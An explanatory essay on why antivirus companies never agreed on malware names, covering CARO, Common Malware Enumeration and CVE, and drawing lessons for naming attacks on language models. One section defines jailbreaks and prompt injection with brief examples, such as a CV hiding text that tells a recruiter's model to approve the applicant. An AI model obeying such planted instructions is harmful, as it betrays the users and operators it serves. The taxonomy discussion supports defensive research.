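# What malware naming teaches about shared taxonomies of attacks on language models

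## What is a shared name for an attack supposed to do?

Malware is malicious software such as viruses, ransomware and password stealers. Antivirus companies name most of it, each largely on its own, so one program often has several names. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher who helped draw up the industry's first naming scheme in 1991, dates the confusion to about the time the first computer viruses appeared. Research on attacks against large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has developed a similar problem within a few years. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found a single attack under 29 names in 376 papers. People want such names to serve more than one purpose, and some of the trouble in both fields comes from expecting one name to serve them all.

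### One malicious file and its names

In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in updates for Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds. A backdoor is a program that lets an outsider operate the machine it runs on. The security company FireEye named this one Sunburst, but Microsoft's antivirus product reports it as Trojan:MSIL/Solorigate.BR!dha. Microsoft uses the case in its help pages as an example of how names for the same malware can differ.

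A string like this is a detection name, the text that an antivirus product prints when it flags a file. The parts have set meanings, which Microsoft explains in its documentation:

| Piece | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Trojan | The type: what the malware does on the computer |
| MSIL | The platform: here, code for Microsoft's .NET framework |
| Solorigate | The family: the group of related malware |
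| BR | The variant: letters that Microsoft gives out in sequence |
| !dha | A suffix for Microsoft's internal use |

Some of these pieces are less informative than they look. Strictly, a trojan is a program that poses as something useful so that people will run it. That fits Sunburst, which came inside a legitimate product's update. But the German antivirus company G DATA (2019) warns that "trojan" is also the default type in unspecific detection names, where it means little more than "malware".

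The variant letters need the same caution. If they run like spreadsheet columns (A to Z, then AA, AB and so on), BR is the seventieth. Microsoft's documentation describes each letter as a distinct version of the family, which would mean seventy versions of Solorigate. But G DATA says that across the industry the variant part is mostly just a counter that distinguishes detection signatures (patterns the product searches for). It therefore seems safer to read BR as the seventieth signature for Solorigate than as its seventieth version.

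When people ask what a piece of malware is called, they usually want the name of its family. G DATA's *Malware family naming hell is our own fault* (2021) defines a family as a group of samples (individual malicious files) with a common code base. A variant, strictly, is a subgroup whose samples all depart from that code base in the same notable way. Two variants of the ransomware family Petya, for example, differ most visibly in the colour of the ransom note. Microsoft defines a family more loosely, by common characteristics that include attribution to the same authors. Two companies could therefore sort the same files into different families even without disagreeing about any name.

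Analysts identify an exact file by its hash, a fixed-length string computed from the file's contents. Identical copies have the same hash, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. The *Malware Analysis Report* on the SolarWinds attack from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the detection names that 23 antivirus products gave one Sunburst file, whose hash begins 32519b85. Fifteen of the names contain "Sunburst" in some spelling, and Microsoft's contains "Solorigate". The other seven contain no family name. One of them is just "Backdoor", and another has "Agent" in the family position, which is the industry's default for an unknown or insignificant family. CISA's own detection rule for the file, in the same report, gives the family as SOLAR_FIRE.

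Sunburst, Solorigate and SOLAR_FIRE are aliases for one malware family, and some malware has many more names. When the Petya variant that G DATA calls EternalPetya broke out, all the antivirus companies were working on it on the same day, and G DATA lists eleven other names for it, including NotPetya and ExPetr. Different malware can also share a name. A piece of ransomware called JesusCrypt appeared in 2019, and a different one with the same name appeared in 2021.

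In the Sunburst case, the example file on Microsoft's help page (hash beginning a25cadd4) is different from the one CISA analysed. Both files have the same Microsoft detection name, down to the suffix, so nobody could tell from the name alone which one they had found.

### Attacks written in words

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, since it processes both as text. Most of the attacks discussed here exploit this.

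Companies that build an application on a model usually give the model a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's text. In an example from the US standards institute NIST (2025), the model is told that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training makes it refuse. Suppose a model declines to write an insulting limerick about a real person, and the user asks again for the limerick as a speech by the villain in a play. If the model then writes it, the second request was a very mild jailbreak.

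Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, for example by telling a translation tool to stop translating and write computer code. The injection is indirect when the text is in something else the model reads, such as a document, a web page or the result from a tool. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them for interview.

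Researchers dispute whether jailbreaks are a kind of prompt injection, but *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) separates the two in a workable way. It defines a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding somebody's instructions. An odd consequence is that an attack is not an injection if there are no instructions to override, however the attacker phrases it. The same sentence can hijack a translation tool and be an ordinary request in a general chatbot, whereas a malicious file is the same sample wherever it is found.

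"Sample" carries over easily to language models, where it means one concrete attack input. Hashes carry over less well. Anyone can compute the hash of a prompt, but changing a comma produces a new hash, and David C notes that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible strings of fifty tokens. That rules out listing attacks string by string, though the figure is not an estimate of how many attacks exist, because almost all of these strings are gibberish.

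### Referring, grouping and counting

A shared name can serve three purposes, which arguments about malware names often confuse. It can identify one thing, so two people know they are talking about the same one. It can group similar things. It can also help people count or decide, for example how many attacks a benchmark covers or which removal tool to run.

An arbitrary tag is enough if a name only has to identify the attack. The non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attackers' tools and methods, and its entry *SUNBURST* (2021) gives the backdoor of that name the identifier S0559. The entry lists Solorigate as another name for the same software and records the type and platform in separate fields. MITRE can revise any of those fields without changing the identifier, and the entry had reached version 2.5 by December 2023.

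Bontchev objects to using numbers as names for malware because they carry almost no information about its properties, two nearly identical variants can end up with very different numbers, and people misremember numbers. He is right on all three points, but the first two only count against a number that is supposed to group malware as well as identify it.

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. Grouping is useful because, as Bontchev points out, viruses with similar code usually need similar methods of detection and removal, so a researcher who can place a new virus in a known family already has a hint about how to deal with it. But a category cannot identify a single member, as Bontchev's account of a scheme by the Russian researcher Nikolai Bezrukov shows. Bezrukov built names out of a virus's properties. The virus Cascade stays in memory (R), infects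 program files of the COM type (C) and adds 1,701 bytes to them, so it becomes RC-1701A. One of the viruses in the Phoenix family has the same three properties but is otherwise unrelated to Cascade, and it would become RC-1701B or something close to it. The rules sort both viruses correctly, but the two names differ only in the final letter, which is an arbitrary identifier added to the category.

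Computer security had this argument in 1999, about software vulnerabilities. Eugene Spafford wrote in a mailing-list message, *The nomenclature process in other fields*, that nobody had yet identified the underlying structure an unambiguous taxonomy would need. Without further research, he wrote, an enumeration, or plain list, was "about the best we can hope for." *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) had proposed such a list that January, arguing from the history of chemistry that a list can come before a classification. Lavoisier and colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, and chemists had long been able to talk to each other about the elements by the time Mendeleev's periodic table appeared in 1869.

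It is a good argument, but even a list involves some classification, because somebody has to decide what counts as one entry. Mann and Christey noted that one database might list "buffer overflow" (a broad kind of programming error) as a single vulnerability, while another might list every faulty version of every program separately. They proposed using the level of detail that existing security tools already shared, somewhere between those extremes. That works where tools have converged on a level on their own, but otherwise people have to agree on which items count as the same before they can number them.

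Counting also depends on that agreement. Mann and Christey wanted to know how many vulnerabilities there were in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One scanning tool had 13 separate checks for NFS problems, and each check cited the same 6 public advisories. A second database returned 20 entries and a third returned 4. They could not tell whether the answer was 13, 6, 20, 4 or some combination, so they could not say how complete any of the databases was. Matching entries across the databases was also hard. Without common names, each pair of databases needs its own crosswalk, a table that maps the names in one to the names in the other. Ten databases would need 45 of these tables, but only ten if each database mapped its names to a common list.

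Inconsistent names can delay urgent decisions. Bontchev describes a user whose scanner reports MyDoom.D and who asks an expert what the virus does. The expert can't answer from the name, because different scanners, or different versions of one scanner, may use it for different viruses. The expert needs the file, but the user may be unwilling to send it if, for example, it is a confidential document, and the company's machines may be down in the meantime.

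Bontchev describes another user, whose scanners reported the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought she had five viruses. When one scanner removed the virus and the others stopped reporting it, she concluded that the remaining viruses "had noticed the death of their friend and were now hiding".

The five names all referred to one virus, but nothing showed her this, so she counted five. The names failed at reference, and the miscount followed from that. Grouping was not the problem, because she would have been just as confused if her scanners had all classified the virus as the same kind. A list of aliases, with no theory of viruses behind it, would have cleared up the confusion. Her product still detected and removed the virus under whichever name it used, which may be part of why its makers tolerated the inconsistent names.

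Someone who read about one jailbreak under five names would miscount just as they would with a virus, and Iyer and colleagues find that duplicate names do inflate the apparent number of attacks on language models. Other parts of malware naming depend heavily on malware being a file. Members of a family, in G DATA's sense, must share a code base. When criminals compress or encrypt a program to disguise it, an analyst can often remove the disguise and find the same code underneath. It is much less clear what, if anything, underlies two differently worded prompts that have the same effect. Anyone applying the lessons of malware naming to language models therefore first needs to separate those that concern naming in general from those that concern only executable files.

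## Why did antivirus companies never agree on names?

Antivirus companies never agreed on names because their researchers had no reliable way to decide which name a particular file should have, and the companies had little reason to pay for one. The researchers did agree early on how to write a name. Three of them drew up a common format in 1991, and most products still print names that resemble it.

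### Naming by place, length and number

People named the first computer viruses after the places where they found them, such as Lehigh, Yale, Jerusalem and Vienna. Bontchev's 2005 paper, *Current Status of the CARO Malware Naming Scheme*, explains why this method and its early rivals failed. Researchers who found the same virus in two cities gave it two names, and unrelated viruses found in one city could get the same name.

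Other researchers named a virus after its infective length, the number of bytes it adds to a file. This was an improvement because anyone could measure it. But unrelated viruses can have the same length, and the same virus can add different lengths to different types of file. Jerusalem, for example, adds 1,808 bytes to COM files and 1,813 to EXE files, which are both DOS programs. Names based on a virus's behaviour failed for similar reasons. Cascade and Falling_Letters_Boot both make letters fall down the screen, and many viruses do nothing visible. Serial numbers avoid these problems, but Bontchev rejected them as uninformative and hard to remember.

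### The CARO scheme

The Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO) began in December 1990 with fewer than ten members. Fridrik Skulason, one of its founders, describes it in *CARO* (1994) as an informal group of people who drink beer, eat pistachios and exchange information about viruses. Members joined as individuals and did not represent their employers. Skulason, Bontchev and Alan Solomon formed its naming committee and wrote the 1991 naming convention.

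The convention groups viruses into families by the similarity of their code, although the committee conceded in the original CARO document that "a formal definition of a family is impossible". Under its naming rules, researchers may not use obscene names or name a family after a company or a living person, unless that person provably wrote the virus. They should also avoid activation dates, such as Friday 13th, because another virus in the family may activate on a different day.

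While there were fewer than 10,000 known malicious programs, CARO's members met at conferences and decided what to call each one. When the number grew too large for such meetings, only the committee's naming convention remained, and *A Virus by Any Other Name* (Raiu, 2002) points out that the convention made no attempt to unify family names across products.

The original format had four levels, running from the family down to the minor variant. It had no place for the type of malware or the platform, which mattered little when nearly all malware was viruses for DOS. A revision in 2002 added both, and the full format became:

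`type://platform/family.group.length.variant@modifier!comment`

Only the family and the variant are required in a name. Bontchev explains the parts of the name virus://VBS/VBSWG.J@mm in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (2004), and the table shows how his explanation fits the format.

| Part | What it records | In this name |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of malware, such as virus, trojan or backdoor | virus |
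| Platform | The system or language the malware needs to run | VBS: the VBScript language |
| Family | Malware with similar code | VBSWG: a kit that generates viruses |
| Group | A subfamily, now discouraged for new malware | Absent |
| Length | The infective length, now mostly for older viruses | Absent |
| Variant | The order of discovery within the family | J: the tenth |
| Modifier | Urgent facts, such as how the malware spreads | @mm: it mails itself out in bulk |
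| Comment | Anything the antivirus company wants to add | Absent |

The public knew this virus as Anna Kournikova, after the tennis player whose picture it was disguised as. CARO's rule about living people excluded that name, and Raiu found no product using it. But many products called the virus SST, because their makers thought customers would struggle to remember or pronounce VBSWG. Bontchev admits that VBSWG was an obscure name. When researchers first saw the kit, it was one more buggy virus generator, and nobody could have known that the tenth virus made with it would become famous.

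### Two correct names for one virus

Bontchev's 2005 paper gives six causes for the confusion: too much malware, too little time, no common standard, no reliable way to identify a sample, no reliable way to classify a new one, and no means of enforcement. He thought CARO had largely solved the lack of a standard, though its standard had to allow for differences in what products could do. Some scanners could print only capital letters, so MyParty and MYPARTY count as the same name.

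Identification was harder. Suppose one scanner reports a virus as Win32/MyDoom.BQ and another reports the same virus as Win32/MyDoom.ED. Both names comply with the scheme, but the scheme cannot settle which is right, if either is, because its rules cover only how to build a name, not which sample the name belongs to.

The variant letters make such conflicts hard to avoid. Researchers assign them in order of discovery, so two laboratories that receive the same two new variants in opposite orders may give the same letter to different variants. New families were rare enough for companies to coordinate, but several new variants of a family could appear in one day. Bontchev thought any serious attempt to reduce the confusion should concentrate on variants.

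In August 2004, a user on a security mailing list complained that he still couldn't tell whether MyDoom-M and MyDoom-O were the same. FitzGerald (2004), who had published the description of the 2002 revision, replied that they ought to be different, since only one scanner used a hyphen in variant names. But he added that the virus Sophos called MyDoom-M might well be MyDoom.O in another company's product.

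In Virus Bulletin (2004), the independent researcher Andrew Lee distinguished a naming *convention*, which governs how people construct names, from naming *convergence*, which means that everyone uses the same name. In his survey, 61 of 62 respondents said a standard naming scheme would be useful. Lee warns that the survey was not very scientific, and he suspects that the respondents wanted different things. Researchers need detailed information about a virus, whereas administrators mostly need to know whether two alerts concern the same threat. Lee once told a closed mailing list that a company could not yet detect the virus Bagle.b, but the company did detect it, under the name Tanx.a.

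Classifying malware was difficult even at the level of families. Under the CARO rules, an analyst first removes any encryption or compression and then compares the code of two programs. In the test described in Bontchev's paper, the analyst finds the proportion of each program's short code strings, about 12 to 16 bytes long, that also occur in the other program, and averages the two proportions. An average above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6 means the programs are related, while unrelated programs usually score 0.05 or less. For example, a program of 1,000 bytes contains 989 overlapping strings of 12 bytes. If two programs of that size each have 600 strings that occur in the other, they score 0.61 and count as related.

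Another rule puts two programs in the same family if both are related to some third program, even if they fail the test with each other. Two laboratories can therefore follow the rules correctly and still disagree, because a laboratory that has the third program in its collection will find one family and a laboratory that has never seen it will find two.

Researchers had good tools in one area, macro viruses, which live in documents such as Word files. A program called F-VBACRC could compute identifying data for these viruses, using plug-ins from several rival antivirus companies, and researchers could compare the data without exchanging the virus. Another tool, Raiu's MIRA, listed the ten known macro viruses most similar to a new one, so an analyst usually had to examine only one to five by hand. According to Bontchev, even a beginner could learn to name macro viruses properly with this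 help.

The companies, the scheme and the commercial pressures were the same, so the lack of tools was probably a large part of the problem elsewhere. But Bontchev gives no figures for how well macro virus names agreed, and the tools relied on unpaid work. MIRA used a collection that he maintained himself. A similar tool for script viruses was used less, mostly because nobody would maintain a collection of them.

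For everything else, analysts had to work by hand and quickly. Bontchev put the number of known malicious programs at about 200,000, and in many months more than 5,000 new ones appeared. He could train a new employee to add detection for simple viruses in a couple of days, but learning to classify viruses took years, so the person who named a virus was often not qualified to do it. FitzGerald explains that many analysts also worked in physically isolated laboratories without email or web access, so they could not easily look up what competitors were calling a virus.

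CARO members had an informal rule that the first researcher to circulate a new virus under an acceptable name had priority, but sometimes several did so almost simultaneously. Another idea was to prepare a list of names in advance, as meteorologists do for hurricanes, and use them only for viruses that spread. Bontchev objected in Virus Bulletin that meteorologists can recognize a hurricane immediately, while nobody can tell on the first day whether a virus will spread. He also expected marketing departments to demand a listed name for any obscure virus their company found, because the name would bring press coverage.

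### Why nobody built a reference collection

Without automatic tools, researchers could still have compared each new sample with a reference collection, a complete set of known malware with the correct name attached to each item. Biologists work this way. In SC Media's *What's In a Name?*, Sarah Gordon of Symantec gives the example of a botanist who can, in principle, check a plant against a reference specimen to confirm that it is *Primula veris*. CARO had no shared collection, and most members kept their own. Computer magazines sometimes asked for access to the "CARO collection", and Skulason had to explain that it didn't exist.

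The first obstacle was staffing. Bontchev estimated that a complete collection would need a fairly large team of experts working full-time. The team had to be independent of antivirus companies to avoid bias, but virtually everyone with the skills already worked for one.

The keepers of a reference collection also had to decide who could access it, because it contains working malware. If they admitted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, the malware would soon end up on the sites where virus collectors trade, but if they were too strict, they would shut out legitimate newcomers to the industry.

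The keepers of the collection could have kept the samples to themselves and told outsiders only the names. But a company without access that submitted a new virus would lose its lead, because it would have to wait for a name while competitors with access could use the sample to start work on detection. A collection had been necessary because there was no tool that could compute identifying data for any sample. Bontchev's solution was a tool of this kind, which would let people share the data instead of the malware.

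A smaller collection was possible, limited to viruses that people had reported spreading on real computers. The WildList Organization published a list of these viruses with their aliases and supplied antivirus developers with samples, called WildCore. The list's entry for J&M.A, for example, gives the other names Jimi and Hasita. Gordon thought WildCore had effectively become the missing reference set for these viruses. But Bontchev did not accept that the WildList was a reliable record of what was spreading, and he complained that its maintainers ignored the accepted names.

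Timing limited what any such list could do. In another message from August 2004, FitzGerald notes that the worst confusion tends to come in the first few hours after someone isolates a fast-spreading virus, so correcting the name later helps little.

The amount of malware may be less of an obstacle to naming families than it seems. G DATA's analyst, who called for a public, vetted database in 2021, points out that the huge figures in industry reports are counts of samples or attempted infections. Malpedia, a public database from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, listed only 2,023 families at the time. The analyst guessed that a few thousand more existed, which a well-organised team could plausibly manage. Variants would still be a problem, and it would still be unclear who would pay.

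### Companies sell detection

To protect a computer, an antivirus product has to detect malware, which means telling malicious files from harmless ones. Identifying malware means going further and working out which malware a file contains. G DATA's analyst says the big testing organisations, such as AV-Test and AV-Comparatives, score products only on detection. A company that improved its naming would therefore not score any higher.

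Gordon's SC Media article defends this arrangement. Exact identification takes analysts' time, slows scanning and makes updates larger, and a user whose product has removed a virus may not care which variant it was. Harley (2010), in *Malware classification and the lovely bones*, similarly argues that his company, ESET, should identify a sample exactly only when it needs to, because tens of thousands arrive every day. Both worked for antivirus companies, but their argument seems right for protection. The problem is that products still print names that look like the result of exact identification.

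Many malware names come from generic detection, in which one rule catches many different programs. ESET's *Win32/Conficker.AQ* (2009) gives the example of malware that misuses Autorun, the Windows feature that starts programs automatically. Two such programs can get the same name without sharing any code. By 2009, names such as Troj/Agent and Generic Trojan were common. Myers (2009), in *Malware without name still malware*, expected the trend toward generic names to continue because customers had not complained when it began, and suggested that specific naming might be "a dead concept".

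Some placeholder names look like family names. G DATA's guide to detection names explains that Artemis refers to a McAfee detection technology, Razy to one from Bitdefender and WisdomEyes to one from Baidu. All three mean that the family is unknown. Kryptik means only that the file is packed, or compressed or encrypted to hide its contents. In one of G DATA's examples, several products correctly recognise a packed sample of the Ursnif family, while others report Trojan.Agent.DGAT, Artemis!15B2A3D1E076 and Trojan.Win32.Krypt. These three names are not aliases for Ursnif, because the products that report them have not identified the family.

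The 1991 scheme also had catch-all names, such as SillyC, which covered small, unremarkable viruses that did not stay in memory and infected only COM files. SillyC at least described the virus, whereas Artemis describes only how McAfee found the file.

Generic detection can also put malware in the wrong family. When a new virus triggers a rule written for an existing family, the product reports it under that family's name. Bontchev observes in Virus Bulletin that the product's maker is usually happy to have caught the virus before anyone else and in no hurry to correct the name. Sometimes researchers officially accept the mistake, and it becomes a precedent for later variants.

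Correcting a name costs money. By the time anyone notices a mistake, the name may be in press releases, web pages and printed manuals. If the company then changes it, customers who can't find the old name may think that the product has stopped detecting the virus. At one large company, according to FitzGerald, a great deal of support material depended on the exact name that the scanner printed. Some companies had a policy of never renaming anything.

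G DATA's analyst gives the example of a loader, a program that installs other malware. Colleagues had filed it under Gozi, one of the programs it installed. The analyst noticed the error and renamed the loader GooLoad, but researchers at Sophos settled on GootLoader at about the same time. G DATA kept GooLoad because changing the name again would have meant editing many detection signatures and cleaning routines without improving protection.

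CARO could do nothing about this except persuade people. Many of its members could not even impose a name on their own employers, and some companies ignored the scheme. FitzGerald thought only a very large government, or several together, might have enough leverage, by writing naming standards into their purchasing terms. Even then, he expected that companies might comply by reporting both Bagle.AA and Bagle.AB as plain "Bagle", which would make the names agree better by removing information.

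### What survived of the scheme

Microsoft still says it names malware according to the CARO scheme. Its name for the SolarWinds backdoor, Trojan:MSIL/Solorigate.BR!dha, follows CARO's order, with the suffix !dha where CARO put the company's own comments. Many of CARO's platform codes are still in use, including VBS for VBScript and W97M for Word macros. Microsoft has also made changes, such as listing "worm" as a type of malware, which CARO had refused to do because researchers had at least three incompatible definitions of the word.

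Other companies kept most of the parts and rearranged them. G DATA's 2019 comparison of eleven antivirus companies includes Trojan:Win32/Gandcrab.AF from Microsoft and HEUR:Trojan.Win32.Nymaim.gen from Kaspersky. Anyone who knows the scheme can find the type, platform and family in both. Neither name includes the infective length, since most malware no longer infects files.

The part of a name that shows the kind of system affected, such as W32 or VBS, is useful even when the family names conflict. In Lee's survey for Virus Bulletin, 39 per cent of corporate administrators thought it was the most important part, compared with 22 per cent of researchers. An administrator whose machines do not run Windows can often dismiss a W32 or VBS alert, whatever the company calls the family. For telling whether two alerts concern the same malware, Lee thought people should stop expecting a name to describe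 a virus and use it only as a unique identifier. The Common Malware Enumeration soon tried to provide such identifiers.

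## Why was the shared numbering system for malware abandoned?

Common Malware Enumeration (CME) assigned 39 numbers between 2005 and January 2007 and then stopped. MITRE, which ran it for the US government, said the big public outbreaks that CME was meant for had become rare. MITRE was right about the outbreaks, but CME had other aims that did not depend on them. CME also relied on rival companies to compare samples by hand, often within hours, and those companies could sell their products without it.

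### How a threat got its number

The US Department of Homeland Security, Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro made the plan public in a letter in November 2004. According to Virus Bulletin's *Standardised malware naming for the new year* (2004), US-CERT, the department's computer emergency team, would coordinate a database of malware identifiers. The plan was modelled on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the list of software flaws that grew out of Mann and Christey's 1999 proposal.

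CME let companies keep their own names for malware. *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (Kuo and Beck, 2005) gives the example of two products that report one outbreak as NewOutbreak.A!M-555 and OldFamily.CC!M-555. A user who sees M-555 at the end of both names knows that they refer to the same outbreak, which is what Bontchev's user with the five names for Kampana needed to know.

CME numbers served only as identifiers. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration Initiative Press Q&A* explains that CME left dates out because people had relied incorrectly on the year in CVE numbers. The server also picked numbers at random so nobody could guess the next one and use it without asking.

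Each CME number referred to a "threat", meaning all the files involved in one outbreak. For example, Nimda was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it spread by email, through web pages and by attacking web servers directly. One CME number would have covered all of these forms. MITRE limited CME to threats that were widespread, severe or prominent in the news.

Only members could submit a sample. At first these were 11 organisations, including Microsoft, Symantec, McAfee and Kaspersky, and membership was by invitation. Beck (2006), in *The CME Process*, sets out the procedure:

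1. A member who found an important new threat uploaded a sample to a secure server, with any analysis available.
2. If nobody had requested a number in the previous two hours, the server issued one immediately and notified the other members.
3. The server passed the sample to all the members, encrypted so that only they could open it, and kept no copy.
4. For the next two hours, the server issued no more numbers automatically. A member who asked for one saw a list of the recent requests instead.
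5. The members then decided whether the new sample was the same threat as an earlier one. If it was, it took the existing number. If not, the member could override the moratorium and force a new number.

The moratorium existed because several companies often found the same worm at about the same time. When members disagreed about a sample, they discussed it by email or conference call until they agreed. Kuo and Beck call this deconfliction, a term they took from the military, and Beck considered it the hardest part of the process.

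The arrangement avoided some of the problems that had prevented a reference collection. MITRE did not have to guard a store of working malware, and a company that submitted a sample did not have to wait for a name while its competitors got ahead. Outsiders gained less because, as Beck admitted, someone with their own sample could not necessarily work out its CME number, so they still needed an antivirus company to tell them.

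### Deciding whether two threats were the same

Beck's draft contains twelve guidelines for deconfliction. Under the most important, G9, threats with "functional differences" got different numbers. Any byte difference in the code counted, even a changed email subject line.

G9 would have been unworkable on its own because a lot of malware changes its own bytes as it spreads, so guidelines G10 and G11 added exceptions. Under G10, anything the malware generated at random, such as a random subject line, did not count as a difference. Under G11, neither did packing, which can change most of the bytes in a file without changing what the program does.

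These exceptions are sensible, but they meant that nobody could apply G9 just by comparing two files. Most of the work was deciding which bytes to compare. Suppose two copies of a worm arrive in emails that differ only in the subject line. They are two threats if the worm's author edited the line by hand, but one if the worm chooses its subject lines at random. The emails look the same either way, so an analyst has to unpack the program and find the code that writes the line.

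G9 could also use up numbers quickly. Several slightly different Bagle files appeared on 1 March 2005, and Beck writes that they would have needed five numbers. Yet the same document allowed a single number for a group of threats that were too minor to qualify separately. CME-540 covered dozens of bots (programs that let an attacker control other people's computers) that appeared soon after Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows, although under G9 each was a separate threat. A CME number could therefore refer to one exact program or to a large group of different ones.

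One file could also have several numbers. G1 gave the same number to every file in a threat, including files the malware downloaded after infecting a machine. If two threats downloaded the same file, that file had both numbers. Beck accepted that a product might be able to show only the first number, so a victim of the second outbreak could see the first outbreak's number. G2 limited this by excluding any file that attackers put up for download more than 48 hours after the outbreak began.

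For all that, the numbers could clear up real confusion. On 14 August 2006 MITRE assigned numbers to two similar bots, and MITRE's *News & Events (2006 Archive)* (2006) lists what 14 companies called them. These are five of the pairs, without the prefixes and suffixes:

| Company | CME-482 | CME-762 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Graweg.A | Graweg.B |
| Fortinet | Graweg.B | Graweg.A |
| Sophos | Cuebot-L | Cuebot-M |
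| Symantec | Wargbot | Wargbot |
| Kaspersky | IRCBot.st | IRCBot.st |

Microsoft and Fortinet gave the two bots the same family name but swapped the variant letters, which is what Bontchev expected when two laboratories receive new variants in opposite orders. Anyone comparing the names would have confused the two bots, and could have used the shared numbers to correct the mistake. But five of the 14 companies used a single name for both bots, so their customers could not tell from the name which number applied.

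### MITRE's explanation and its critics'

MITRE explains on the closed website, *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)*, that it stopped because malware shifted in late 2006 from widespread outbreaks to "more localized, targeted threats", which left the general public with much less need of common identifiers. MITRE moved the work into a project called Malware Attribute Enumeration and Characterization, which describes malware by its properties.

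The rate of numbering fits this explanation, but the timing does not fit very well. MITRE had assigned about 23 numbers by late September 2005, some six months after the server opened, but only 16 more in the next 16 months. The slowdown therefore began about a year before the date MITRE gives. The security columnist Larry Seltzer noticed it at the time. In *CME Malware Naming System Never Had a Chance* (2006), he guessed that 2005 had ten or fewer significant outbreaks, and asked who needed a numbering system for so few.

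In November 2006 MITRE extended CME to the most prevalent viruses, whether or not they were in the news. It assigned only one more number, CME-711, which went to the Storm worm in January 2007. MITRE's *News & Events (2007 Archive)* (2007) shows that companies still had not agreed on a name for the worm. CA called it Pecoan, ESET Fuclip, Microsoft Nuwar and Panda Alanchum.

Kuo and Beck had wanted CME to reduce public confusion and to help antivirus companies communicate with each other and with the rest of the security industry. A decline in outbreaks removed only the first purpose. Professionals still need to know whether they are discussing the same malware when an attack is targeted, as it was with the malware known as both Sunburst and Solorigate.

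eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reported that some of the audience at CME's public launch in Dublin objected to its dependence on the major antivirus companies and to its invitation-only membership. Kuo said he would suggest admitting more companies. By August 2006, Panda, ESET, AhnLab and several others had joined, so closed membership probably wasn't why CME ended.

Another complaint was that the CME website did not link to companies' descriptions of malware. In November 2005, when a variant of the Sober worm numbered CME-681 was spreading, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *the question is not 'why should we have CME IDs?'* pointed out that the site listed nine companies' names for the worm but did not link to their descriptions of it. Schneier (2005), in *CME in Practice*, wrote that this made the system essentially worthless, since customers could get from a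 company's page to CME but not back. MITRE added the links within two weeks of his post, but it had less control over whether companies mentioned the numbers on their own pages. Jose Nazario, a worm researcher, commented under the post that McAfee was one of the best at this and that "no one else really comes close".

Speed was a harder problem to fix. CME covered only important threats, and Seltzer argued that it could take hours to tell whether a threat was important, by which time conflicting names had already spread. The timing was unusually good for CME-24, the best-known number. It belonged to an email worm that companies called Nyxem, Blackmal and MyWife, which was due to delete files on 3 February 2006. MITRE assigned the number ten days earlier, on 24 January.

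Journalists mostly preferred to call the CME-24 worm Kama Sutra. In The Register's *Virus names likely a lost cause* (2006), Beck said CME-24 was "very functional but it's not very sexy". Le Monde did put the number in a headline, however. Two years later, Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky recalled that a variant of Sober, "CME-981", had also attracted attention. He probably meant CME-681, which supports Bontchev's point that people misremember numbers.

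Alex Shipp of the email security company MessageLabs told The Register that his customers had said they found the numbers useful. Bank of America ran several antivirus products at once, with separate teams for the edge and the inside of its network. One of its managers said in CIO Insight's *US-CERT Malware Naming Plan Faces Obstacles* (2005) that common numbers might make a difference to them. The IT director of Norfolk, Virginia, said "I don't care what they name them as long as they kill those ...", but he thought the numbers would make it easier to answer his users' questions. This convenience was unlikely to make many customers change products, so it put little pressure on the antivirus companies.

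Seltzer (2008), in *CME RIP*, thought CME had failed, either because it had let down people who had needed it since January 2007 or because they had not needed it and it was misconceived. He favoured the second explanation. Security teams may instead have needed common identifiers for far more malware than CME's members could compare by hand. CME had averaged about two numbers a month, whereas Schouwenberg told Seltzer that Kaspersky was receiving tens of thousands of unique samples a day.

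### Why numbers for software flaws lasted

CVE, which had the same operator and government sponsor, is still running. It gives each publicly known flaw a number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for a flaw in widely used encryption software. That flaw is better known as Heartbleed, so a number can evidently stay in use alongside a catchier name. In 2005 MITRE still intended to remove the misleading year from CVE numbers, but it never did.

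CVE has the advantage that each flaw belongs to a particular product with a maker. According to eWeek's *No Solution at Hand for the Malware Naming Mess*, the maker often works with MITRE to assign the number, and usually one researcher or company discloses the flaw with a description. So there is normally one account to start from when a flaw gets its number. Malware appears without any announcement, and a dozen companies may be analysing it separately before any of them knows what the others have found.

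The maker also has to fix the flaw and tell customers which update fixes it, which is easier with a number that customers' other security tools recognise. An antivirus company, by contrast, can detect and remove a virus under any name. This difference in incentives probably matters more than the difference in quality between the two numbering schemes.

It is less clear how much CVE's survival depended on flaws being rarer than malware. In 2006 researchers were finding thousands of flaws a year, while thousands of new malicious programs could appear in a month. Bontchev told the Dublin audience that CME was "impossible to achieve", because even CVE had no number for 73 per cent of flaws when he last looked. But if his figure was right, a list can last even when it is very incomplete. By 2008 Seltzer was seeing a CVE number in almost every disclosure.

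CVE has since had to handle many more entries, with about 40,000 new ones in 2024. It manages this partly by letting hundreds of organisations assign numbers. Many of these are software companies that number the vulnerabilities in their own products, which now include AI products. Nothing similar could work for malware, because its authors will not register it.

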